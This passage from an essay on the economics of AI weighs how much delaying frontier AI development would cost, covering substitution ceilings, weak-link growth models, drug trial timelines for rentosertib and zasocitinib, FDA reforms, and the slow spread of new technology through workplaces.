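| Elasticity | Output when intelligence is 10 | Output when intelligence is 100 | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.64 | 2.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | none |

Any elasticity of substitution below 1 puts a ceiling on the gains from AI, but at 0.9 the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter in practice. The gains could therefore still be large even if intelligence and physical inputs are complements.

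### Intelligence saturation

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) build a model of the whole economy on this function. They divide production into an intelligence sector, which covers whatever people can do remotely, and a physical sector. The physical sector includes surgery and classroom teaching, which require a lot of thought but also someone in the room. In their model, AI can eventually do all the work in the intelligence sector, but machines replace people much less easily in the physical sector.

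They set the elasticity between the two sectors at 0.6. In one simulation, AI automates all intelligence work within five years and the stock of AI doubles every six months, while physical capital stays fixed. Wages rise quickly and then level off, because extra intelligence adds less and less to output. They call this intelligence saturation. In another simulation, they set the elasticity at 1.33, and wages eventually keep growing for as long as the stock of AI does.

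Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that nobody has directly measured the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical production. They borrow a value of 0.6 from studies of capital and labor in American manufacturing, because they think capital resembles the physical input and labor the intelligent one. The ceiling on output also depends on the weight given to physical production, which they set at 0.2 for illustration. If both sectors start at 1, the ceiling is about 11 times the starting output, and an economy could grow for a very long time before approaching it.

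Those who argue that the returns to intelligence level off point out that research productivity has been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, and that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual growth. Workers using chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time in a Danish study and 5.4 percent in an American survey from 2024. These results fit a low ceiling on what intelligence can add, but there are other explanations. Research productivity may be falling because the remaining problems are harder and take more intelligence to solve, in which case extra intelligence could still be very valuable. The chatbots in these studies were also far weaker than the AI agents of 2026.

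More recent experience is ambiguous too. Noah Smith, the economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks superhuman AI has already arrived, but sees people living basically the same lives as before. That could mean that a shortage of physical inputs is limiting AI's effects, or only that people have had little time to use it.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) splits the economy into many tasks instead of two sectors and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between them. Each task is then a weak link, meaning that a shortage of it holds back total output however well the others go. The idea comes from O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

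They first ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks while nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of all spending, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When s is one half and σ is 0.5, this ceiling is 2, as in the CES example. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3.

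For cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain in GDP is 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. (Their March 2026 draft has 18, but Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports 19 from the version that Jones published that summer, and the formula also gives 19.) At an elasticity of 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 GDP would more than triple. Although small compared with an infinite increase, a 19 percent gain equals almost nine years of US growth at the 2 percent annual rate the country has averaged since 1870.

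In their full model, automation produces new ideas, and the ideas lead to more automation. They simulate two futures. In the slow one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the fast one, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the newest results, from Jones's May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth in the slow future rises from 2 percent a year to between 2.3 and 3.0 percent over several decades. In the fast future, it reaches 13 percent by 2040, compared with 9.6 percent in the March draft.

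What separates the two futures is the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. At the start of a simulation, it is approximately

Φ = (0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here 0.5 percent is how fast people get better at their tasks each year, 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate, and x is how fast the share of tasks that still need people shrinks. The factor 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity, set at 0.3. In the slow future, x is 1.7 percent and Φ is about 1, so growth rises very gradually. In the fast future, x is 4 percent and Φ is about 2, so growth keeps accelerating until income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. If the elasticity were 0.5 and nothing else changed, the slow future's Φ would be 1.3, which is high enough for growth to explode eventually.

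Even in the fast scenario, growth would not become explosive if some essential tasks always needed people. If machines became infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but could never do the other 5 percent, output would rise by a factor of about 3.6. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks.

The historical data behind these simulations are weak. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each industry and when, a measurement they call heroic. Their data imply that machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The fast future also starts with growth of 4.7 percent a year in 2020, more than twice the American average, so its dates are a poor guide to when changes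 would actually happen.

In the talk, Jones expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, but over 30 years instead of five. In the essay of the same name, Jones adds that weak links may bring harms sooner even as they slow the benefits, because breaking one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do a lot of damage. GDP also misses part of the gain. Conversable Economist points out that decades of extra healthy life might be worth more to people than the growth in GDP.

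### When AI makes more of what is scarce

The ceiling in these formulas holds only while the other inputs stay scarce, and AI could raise it by producing more of them. In the CES example with intelligence at 100, doubling the physical inputs nearly doubles output, from 1.98 to 3.92. Anyone with a lot of AI would therefore have a strong reason to build laboratories, factories and robots, and could use the AI to design them. AI could also make physical inputs less necessary. An accurate simulation of an animal experiment lets computers do a physical task, and the elasticity rises as more tasks change in this way. Among Amodei's examples, a bigger particle accelerator adds to the scarce inputs, and using cells instead of live animals partly replaces them.

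*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy by the research group Epoch AI, includes this kind of feedback. Investment pays for chips and for research on better chips and algorithms. With more computing power, AI takes over a larger share of the tasks that people do, and many more digital workers become available for each task. Output rises, and the economy invests part of it in more chips and in ordinary machines and buildings. Building quickly costs extra. Users of the model can add an input in fixed supply, such as land, and can choose how complementary the tasks are and how much computing power it takes to automate all of them. Jones and Tonetti count the model among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth.

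Full automation makes such growth possible because machines can then do everything needed to make more machines. The yearly growth rate of this capital stock is the share of output invested times the output per unit of capital, minus the share lost to wear and tear. Jones and Tonetti's simulations start with investment at 20 percent of output, output at 40 percent of the capital stock, and wear and tear at 5 percent, so the stock grows by 3 percent a year. If machines become twice as productive, it grows by 11 percent a year, and if four times as productive, by 27 percent. As long as some tasks need people, the same improvements raise output toward a ceiling, and growth slows again. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, many growth models produce growth of 20 percent a year or more once AI can do every task.

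The two camps disagree mainly about how soon AI will be able to do the last tasks, and about how much the economy needs those tasks until then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to economists treating weak links as serious constraints on growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but disagrees with his forecasts. It expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it thinks automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

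Models of AI automation differ in how they treat physical work. In *GATE*, enough computing power eventually automates any task, and manual and cognitive tasks are equally easy to automate. Epoch AI lists this among the model's limitations. Kording and Marinescu assume nearly the opposite, partly because of prices. The price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months, while industrial robots took 30 years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000, and the decline is slowing. But people designed those robots, so neither this trend nor any other existing data can show how fast prices would fall if millions of AI engineers were working on robots.

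### Low returns now and the cost of waiting

While other inputs are scarce, a low marginal return to intelligence makes each improvement in AI less valuable, so less is lost to a delay, though the delay's pass-through is no lower. In the CES example, a model that raises intelligence from 10 to 100 adds 0.16 to output. If the model comes a year late and nothing else changes, the gain also comes a full year late, but only 0.16 of output is lost in the meantime. Kording and Marinescu similarly write that slowing automation reduces growth less the more intelligence saturates. However, a low return on an infinite improvement can still be large. If free cognitive work would add 19 percent to GDP as soon as it became available, a one-year delay would lose almost a fifth of a year's output.

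The return can also be low when a model arrives and high later. Suppose that powerful AI arrives at the start of 2028 but at first only doubles the speed of biological research, because there are too few automated laboratories for it to use. Five years later there are enough, and research goes ten times as fast as it would without AI. Biologists would make 10 years' worth of progress by 2033 and 100 years' worth by 2042.

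If frontier AI is delayed by a year, the effect on when biologists reach the 100-year mark depends on whether powerful AI has to design the laboratories first. If it does, the five slow years also start a year late, and biologists reach the mark 0.9 years late. If companies are already building the laboratories from existing designs and will finish in 2033 regardless, biologists reach it only 0.1 years late, or about five weeks. The marginal return to intelligence when the AI arrives is equally low in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. A treatment that needs only eight years' worth of progress, and would otherwise come in 2032, arrives half a year late in either case.

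Optimists reply to the bottleneck argument that AI will build its own laboratories and robots. If they are right, AI is more valuable, but delaying frontier development also does more harm, because it delays those laboratories and robots too.

The same calculation works for whole economies, with growth rates in place of research speeds. Jones and Tonetti don't simulate a delay, but their results allow a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent during an extra year of waiting and then follows its original path a year late. In the slow future, where growth is about 2.5 percent by 2075, people reach the income they would have had in 2075 about two and a half months late. In the fast future, where growth is 13 percent by 2040, they reach their 2040 income about ten months late. The extra income due to AI comes a full year late in both futures, but ordinary growth during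 the wait makes up most of the difference in the slow one and very little of it in the fast one.

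## The path from an AI discovery to a treated patient

Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology within a decade depends on clinical trials becoming much faster, and trials now take up most of a new drug's development time. Rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung disease, is an example of how a drug's development time is spent. Its makers used AI from the first step and have published the dates of most stages.

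The disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), scars the lungs, and half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the decline but don't reverse it.

### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein that helps drive the disease. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used software to rank possible targets for IPF, drawing on gene activity in patients' lungs, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software ranked a protein called TNIK first, although nobody had studied it as a target for this disease.

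A second program generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape researchers already knew. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first batch bound well to TNIK but barely dissolved, and liver enzymes broke the molecules down too fast, so the team revised the design until it had rentosertib. Going from target to drug candidate took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry itself. Such figures can also omit part of the work. The timeline of an earlier, widely cited AI design excluded the time spent developing the model, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*.

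Researchers next test the drug in cells and animals to see whether it works there and what dose might be safe. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico's researchers, reports that rentosertib reached its first human trial 30 months after the project began. These tests and the paperwork therefore took about another year.

Human trials usually have three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and see how the body handles it. Rentosertib's phase 1 trial had 78 volunteers. Phase 2 tries different doses in patients and looks for signs that the drug works. Phase 3 tests the drug in enough patients, for long enough, to show whether it works. A regulator then reviews the results, insurers or health services decide whether to pay for the drug, and doctors decide whether to prescribe it.

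The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, published average times and success rates for drugs in trials between 2011 and 2020. The table combines them with the figures from Insilico:

| Step | Typical time | Share that go on to the next step | What AI may improve | What still takes time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target and molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | not counted | Speed, and the choice of target | Making and testing molecules |
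| Cell and animal tests | about 1 year (rentosertib) | not counted | Prediction of side effects | Growing cells, dosing animals |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Chance of success | Dosing and watching volunteers |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Chance of success, choice of dose | Finding and treating patients |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Choice of patients, trial size | Long treatment and follow-up |
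| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | Preparing and checking documents | The regulator's review |

The last four steps take 10.5 years, and about one drug in 13 gets through all of them. By these figures, the whole path takes about 14 to 15 years. Even if a computer could design a perfect candidate instantly, it would save at most four years.

Reducing failures in trials might matter more than designing drugs faster. In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only about 40 percent had passed phase 2, a figure based on a small number of drugs. Passing phase 1 depends largely on good chemistry, while phase 2 tests whether the drug acts on the right target, which depends on the biology of the disease. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2 and changed nothing else, about one drug in six would succeed.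 Each drug's trials would take just as long, but patients would spend fewer years waiting for drugs that fail. By the averages above, developers learn that a drug has failed phase 2 about six years after it enters trials.

### Two AI-designed drugs in late 2026

Rentosertib's phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety. Between 72 and 83 percent of patients on the drug, depending on the dose, had at least one adverse event, compared with 71 percent on placebo. The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*). This rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters among the 18 patients on the highest dose (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 milliliters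 among the 17 on placebo (95 percent confidence interval for the change, −116.1 to 75.6).

A gain of about 80 milliliters is enough for patients to notice, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, so the result is promising. But the trial was too small to rule out chance. A rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups anywhere from about −10 to 250 milliliters.

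The last patient finished in August 2024, and Insilico announced the start of phase 3 in July 2026, 23 months later. By the company's comparison, AI had saved 12 to 30 months on the design, so the gap between the two trials was about as long as the time AI had saved. That gap did not include the larger phase 2b trial that often comes in between. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that the company would go straight to phase 3 in China.

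Phase 3 will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The phase 2a trial took nine months to enroll 71 patients at 22 sites. At that pace, enrolling 320 would take almost three and a half years. Insilico can open more sites, but the last patient to join will still need a year of treatment.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from the American company Nimbus, is closer to approval. About 70 percent of patients in two phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, according to Takeda (2026). In a direct comparison, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at that point, against 14 percent on Sotyktu, an older pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis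 blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). As of December 2026, neither zasocitinib nor the drug discussed before it has been approved.

AI's role in zasocitinib is less clear. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's program leader, Graham Heap, credits AI-assisted design. But *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, from Schrödinger, the software company that did the work, describes a physics simulation as the central tool. The simulation calculates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The team first targeted the part of TYK2 that carries out its chemical reaction, but that part is nearly identical in related proteins, so a drug that blocks it tends to block those too. The team switched to another part of TYK2 after a rival, Sotyktu's maker Bristol Myers Squibb, published laboratory evidence that a selective drug could work there. It then used computation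 to find a better molecule for that site. It screened 2.4 million compounds, found very strong binders within three months, and had its candidate within two years of the switch.

These methods are old by the standards of AI. Bruce Booth, Nimbus's chairman, writes in LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022) that the project ran its first computer screen in late 2011 and applied to start human trials in November 2019. If the FDA approves zasocitinib on schedule, patients will get it more than seven years after that application. Rentosertib's patent application has a 2022 number, so the molecule existed by 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Halting frontier development in 2026 would not delay either drug. On similar timelines, most drugs that scientists design with 2026 models won't reach patients until the 2030s.

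Approval doesn't guarantee wide use either. Sotyktu came to market in 2022. Its maker had expected sales in the billions, but 2025 sales were only $291 million.

### How the mRNA vaccines went faster

The COVID-19 vaccines of 2020 are the best-known case of a medicine going from design to patients in under a year. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer got a dose on March 16, and phase 3 began on July 27. The FDA authorized the vaccine for emergency use on December 18, 340 days after the design was settled.

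The two days were possible because of years of earlier work. Researchers studying the related MERS virus had already learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Others had spent decades making mRNA safe and stable enough to inject. Once the genome was available, researchers only had to fill in the new sequence.

Government money then shortened the testing. The US committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna for development and the first 100 million doses, so the company could build production lines before it knew whether the vaccine worked. Companies normally wait for one trial's results before paying for the next, but Moderna started phase 2 in May and phase 3 in July, while researchers were still following volunteers from the earlier trials. The phase 3 trial enrolled 30,000 people in three months. The fastest vaccine before 2020, for mumps in the 1960s,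 took about four years to develop.

Some of the waiting was unavoidable. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. The final count was 196 cases of COVID-19, 185 of them in the placebo group, and these built up within months because the virus was spreading so fast. At half the infection rate, collecting the same evidence would have taken about twice as long. Trials of IPF drugs don't have this advantage, because researchers have to measure lung decline over a year.

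The vaccines are evidence for both sides on whether delaying frontier AI would delay treatments. They show that testing can go several times faster than usual without better AI, if somebody pays for it. But a month's delay in design would probably have delayed the vaccine by a month, even though design took less than 1 percent of the total time, because nearly all the later steps had to wait for it.

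### Approval as the next bottleneck

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulation could hold back the benefits of AI in medicine. He expects AI to produce many more drug candidates for regulators to review, with larger effects and fewer side effects. Some would treat diseases that nobody has treated successfully, and some would be entirely new kinds of therapy. He writes that the FDA and its European counterpart typically take seven to eight years to see a drug through testing and review, partly because their rules are based on the assumption that most candidates don't work and many are unsafe. He warns that "without reforms, AI will simply jam or overload this system."

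He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need to accept AI predictions in place of some experiments. A good enough model of how a drug moves through the body could narrow the range of doses to test. Toxicity predictions could replace some animal studies. A comparison group built by computer from earlier patients' records could reduce the number of people given a placebo. He also wants faster approval for drugs that turn out to work very well. saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* extends the argument to hospitals, insurers and trial networks, any of which can delay an approved drug.

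The FDA had begun to change its rules before Amodei wrote. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs and some others. In June 2025 it offered selected companies reviews in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve.

The FDA's largest change came in February 2026, when it said it would normally ask for one large trial instead of two. Prasad and Makary (2026), then senior FDA officials, write in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial will wrongly favor an ineffective drug 250 times in 10,000, while two trials will both do so only 6 times in 10,000. They argue that regulators can also draw on other evidence because biologists now understand much better how drugs work. Each large trial costs $30 million to $150 million and can take years. AJMC notes that the change matters mainly for common diseases, since the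 FDA already approved many cancer and rare-disease drugs on a single trial. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy.

The same month, the FDA proposed a route for therapies made for individual patients with rare diseases. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance, which is not yet binding policy.

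Another reform aims to shorten the gaps between trials. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* (2026) reports that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told reporters that 45 percent of the time between phase 1 and an application for approval is "dead time" spent on paperwork and administration. On the averages in the table, that would be about four years per drug, more than AI has saved on design so far. In April 2026, the FDA announced two cancer trials in which AstraZeneca and Amgen send it results as they come in, so that a drug might move from one phase to the next without a break. The agency's AI chief hopes to cut total trial time by 20 to 40 percent, but the two trials have only just started and can't confirm that this is achievable.

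Over the summer, the FDA introduced a pilot scheme for faster permission to begin phase 1 human trials (*America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, 2026). The scheme would pair drugmakers with research institutions, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026). In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (2026), Bilodeau doubted that the wider HHS plan would be enough while American trials were losing ground to China.

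The FDA may struggle to carry any of this out. It had more than 1,000 unfilled jobs in November, after a mass departure of staff in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). In December it got another acting commissioner, and some analysts expect it to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

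None of these reforms needs a more capable frontier model, so they can offset a little of a delay in frontier AI development. Suppose they gradually cut the time for trials and approval from seven and a half years to six over the next decade. A drug that enters trials a year later would then get through trials and approval almost two months faster, and patients would wait about ten months longer instead of twelve. If understaffing slowed the FDA down instead, patients would wait more than a year longer.

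### What better predictions could change

Better AI might shorten trials as well as drug design, which would weaken the argument for delay based on slow trials. Amodei notes that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. The number of patients needed generally falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If rentosertib's phase 3 trial needed 80 patients instead of 320, it could enroll them in about ten months instead of 41 at the pace of phase 2a, though each patient would still be treated for a year.

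Better predictions would also make single trials more trustworthy. Suppose a trial passes 90 percent of the drugs that work and 2.5 percent of those that don't. If only one in ten of the drugs tested works, a fifth of those that pass will be ineffective. If half of them work, fewer than 3 percent of those that pass will be. A regulator who trusted AI to weed out bad candidates before trials would therefore have good reason to require less testing. But the regulator would first need a track record of such predictions, which only completed trials can provide.

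Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign that a drug works instead of waiting for a slower result. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored normal blood counts. Regulators didn't wait to see whether patients lived longer, though they later did. Approval came less than three years after the first patient took the drug. AI might find similar early signs for Alzheimer's disease or aging, where trials are slowest. But to show that an early sign predicts the outcome patients care about, researchers need long-term data on both. Studies already under way will provide some of these data on the same schedule whether or not the next frontier model is delayed.

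If a future model found such a sign, a frontier delay would also affect drugs that no AI had designed. A drug about to enter a three-year trial in 2028 might need only a one-year trial if researchers could measure that sign. If the model that finds the sign comes in 2029 instead, the drug could reach patients a year later. In November 2026, Amodei said that Claude already helps scientists do some research in a fraction of the time, but that "all we have are early results", according to Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?*

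### One year's delay, with trials idle and full

Suppose a frontier model finds a drug in January 2028, cell and animal tests take a year, and trials and approval take another seven and a half years. If hospitals have room for the trial when the drug is ready in January 2029, patients get it in July 2036. If the model comes a year late, patients get the drug a year later, in July 2037, so the pass-through is 1.

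If every hospital able to run the trial is busy with other trials until January 2031, patients get the drug in July 2038 whether or not the model is a year late, so the pass-through from the model's delay to the patients' wait is 0.

The pass-through is 0 only if no other drug joins the queue for trials during the extra year. If new drugs keep arriving as fast as hospitals can test them, the queue is as long in 2030 as in 2029, and a drug that joins it a year late starts trials a year late. The patients who need that drug wait a full extra year for it. But another drug takes its earlier place in the queue, so patients as a whole lose only the difference between the two drugs' benefits.

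That difference may be small. Suppose hospitals can start 100 trials a year, and 8 percent of ordinary drug candidates are eventually approved, compared with 12 percent of those from the new model. If ordinary candidates would fill all 100 places in the new model's absence, a year without it means four fewer approved drugs, eight instead of twelve. If those places would otherwise stay empty, a year without it means twelve fewer.

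For most drugs today, the evidence favors the idle case. Zasocitinib's phase 2b results came in November 2022, and Nimbus expected phase 3 to start the next year. Rentosertib's 23-month wait for phase 3 started only when phase 2a ended, and Makary's "dead time" likewise consists of administrative work on a drug that already exists. These delays happen in sequence, so a drug that scientists conceive a year later usually goes through them a year later. The main exceptions are probably drugs for rare diseases, where several may compete for the same few patients.

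That could change if AI multiplies the number of candidates, as Amodei expects. In the jam he warns about, capacity would be full, and a delay in frontier AI would harm patients less.

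## How long useful technology takes to spread

Most uses of AI need no regulator's approval, so an accountant can try a new model the day a company releases it. But many researchers who study earlier technologies expect a new model to take years or decades to change how much accountants produce. If they are right, the harm from delaying frontier development depends on what has to happen during those years and how much of it could begin without the new model.

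### From methods to changed workplaces

The best-known version of this argument is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them each take their own time. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, split the last of these into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by whole organizations:

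| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Experiments on how much it helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
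| Adaptation | Services tailored closely to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Progress at one stage is weak evidence of progress at the next. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. A model that gets nine tasks in ten right may do well on a benchmark, but few people would keep using a travel app that got one booking in ten wrong.

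Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often needs many people to change together. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). It still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because no pilot or airline can modernize it alone.

Slow adoption can also slow the improvement of AI methods. Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads to make the cars safe enough for more roads.

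### Electric factories and hospital alarms

Before electrification, a factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only if manufacturers redesigned their plants. Owners who just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor kept the belts and gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let engineers arrange the machines in the order of the work.

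Electric motors spread slowly through American factories, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In 1899, almost two decades after the first public power stations opened, they supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. Rinehart, who draws on David, dates the real change to after 1914–17, when looser regulation let manufacturers experiment with new production methods.

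Inventing the motor a year later could still have made a difference, despite the forty-year wait. Part of that wait was for old steam-driven factories to wear out, which would have taken just as long without the motor. But engineers could learn to lay out an electric factory only by building some, so they would have started learning a year later.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people or ruin lives. Many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools, according to a summary of their essay in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a program that Epic, a maker of hospital records software, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the program's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, so on old records it could "predict" cases that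 doctors had already spotted. In real hospitals, it missed about two thirds of cases.

Another Epic product, the Deterioration Index, shows how much can depend on the surrounding work. It scores how likely a patient is to get worse. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that deaths fell by 18 percent after RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, linked the score to an automatic alert that calls the rapid response team. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Xi, 2026) describes this as an association, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. If the alert did cause it, patients benefited from a change in who gets called and when, which didn't require a frontier model.

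Suchi Saria, founder of a company that sells early-warning software to hospitals, says in *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care* (NEJM AI Grand Rounds) that good results on past records are only the start. Whether a tool reaches patients depends on tests with new patients, how it fits into doctors' work, and who pays for it. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, October 2026) reported that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham and elsewhere were still ruling out some uses of AI altogether.

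### Paying first and gaining later

When a company reorganizes around a new technology, its staff spend time on training and rewriting procedures that they could have spent serving customers, and the gains come later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises above where it began. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, uses the curve to explain why costs can rise for a while even as the technology improves.

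Part of the dip comes from how statisticians count output. When a company's employees spend hours working out how to use AI well, statisticians count the hours as an input but mostly don't count the resulting know-how as output. If the employees had spent those hours building a warehouse, the warehouse would have counted.

Suppose a company produces 100 units a year. When a new model arrives, it reorganizes for two years, during which it produces 90, and from then on it produces 120. If the model comes a year late, the company's output changes as follows:

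| Year | Model on time | Model a year late | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 100 | +10 |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| 4 and after | 120 | 120 | 0 |

The company loses 20 units in total because of the delay, equal to one year of the eventual gain. But it produces more in the first year of the delay than it otherwise would have, so a slowdown could look harmless or even helpful in the statistics until the lost gains showed up.

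The J-curve is also hard to test, because productivity can be weak both when a company is investing in know-how and when it has bought a useless tool. The only way to distinguish the two is to follow the companies that reorganized earliest and see whether their output has risen yet.

### Having tried AI, using it and producing more

Surveys of who uses AI give the most impressive numbers. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. But such surveys may count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who works with AI agents all day.

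The share of work hours that involve AI is more informative than the share of people who use it. Narayanan compares an earlier figure, that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, with an estimate that only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours involved it. The corresponding estimate of the gain in labor productivity, 0.125 to 0.875 percent, in effect assumes that AI makes the work it is used for 25 percent more productive. On the same assumption, using AI for a fifth of work hours would raise productivity by 5 percent.

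What people use AI for matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that almost a year after OpenAI added models to ChatGPT that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day. They also discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but much of that use was for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

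These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, but a more recent review found a similar gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually, but judge the effects so far to be small.

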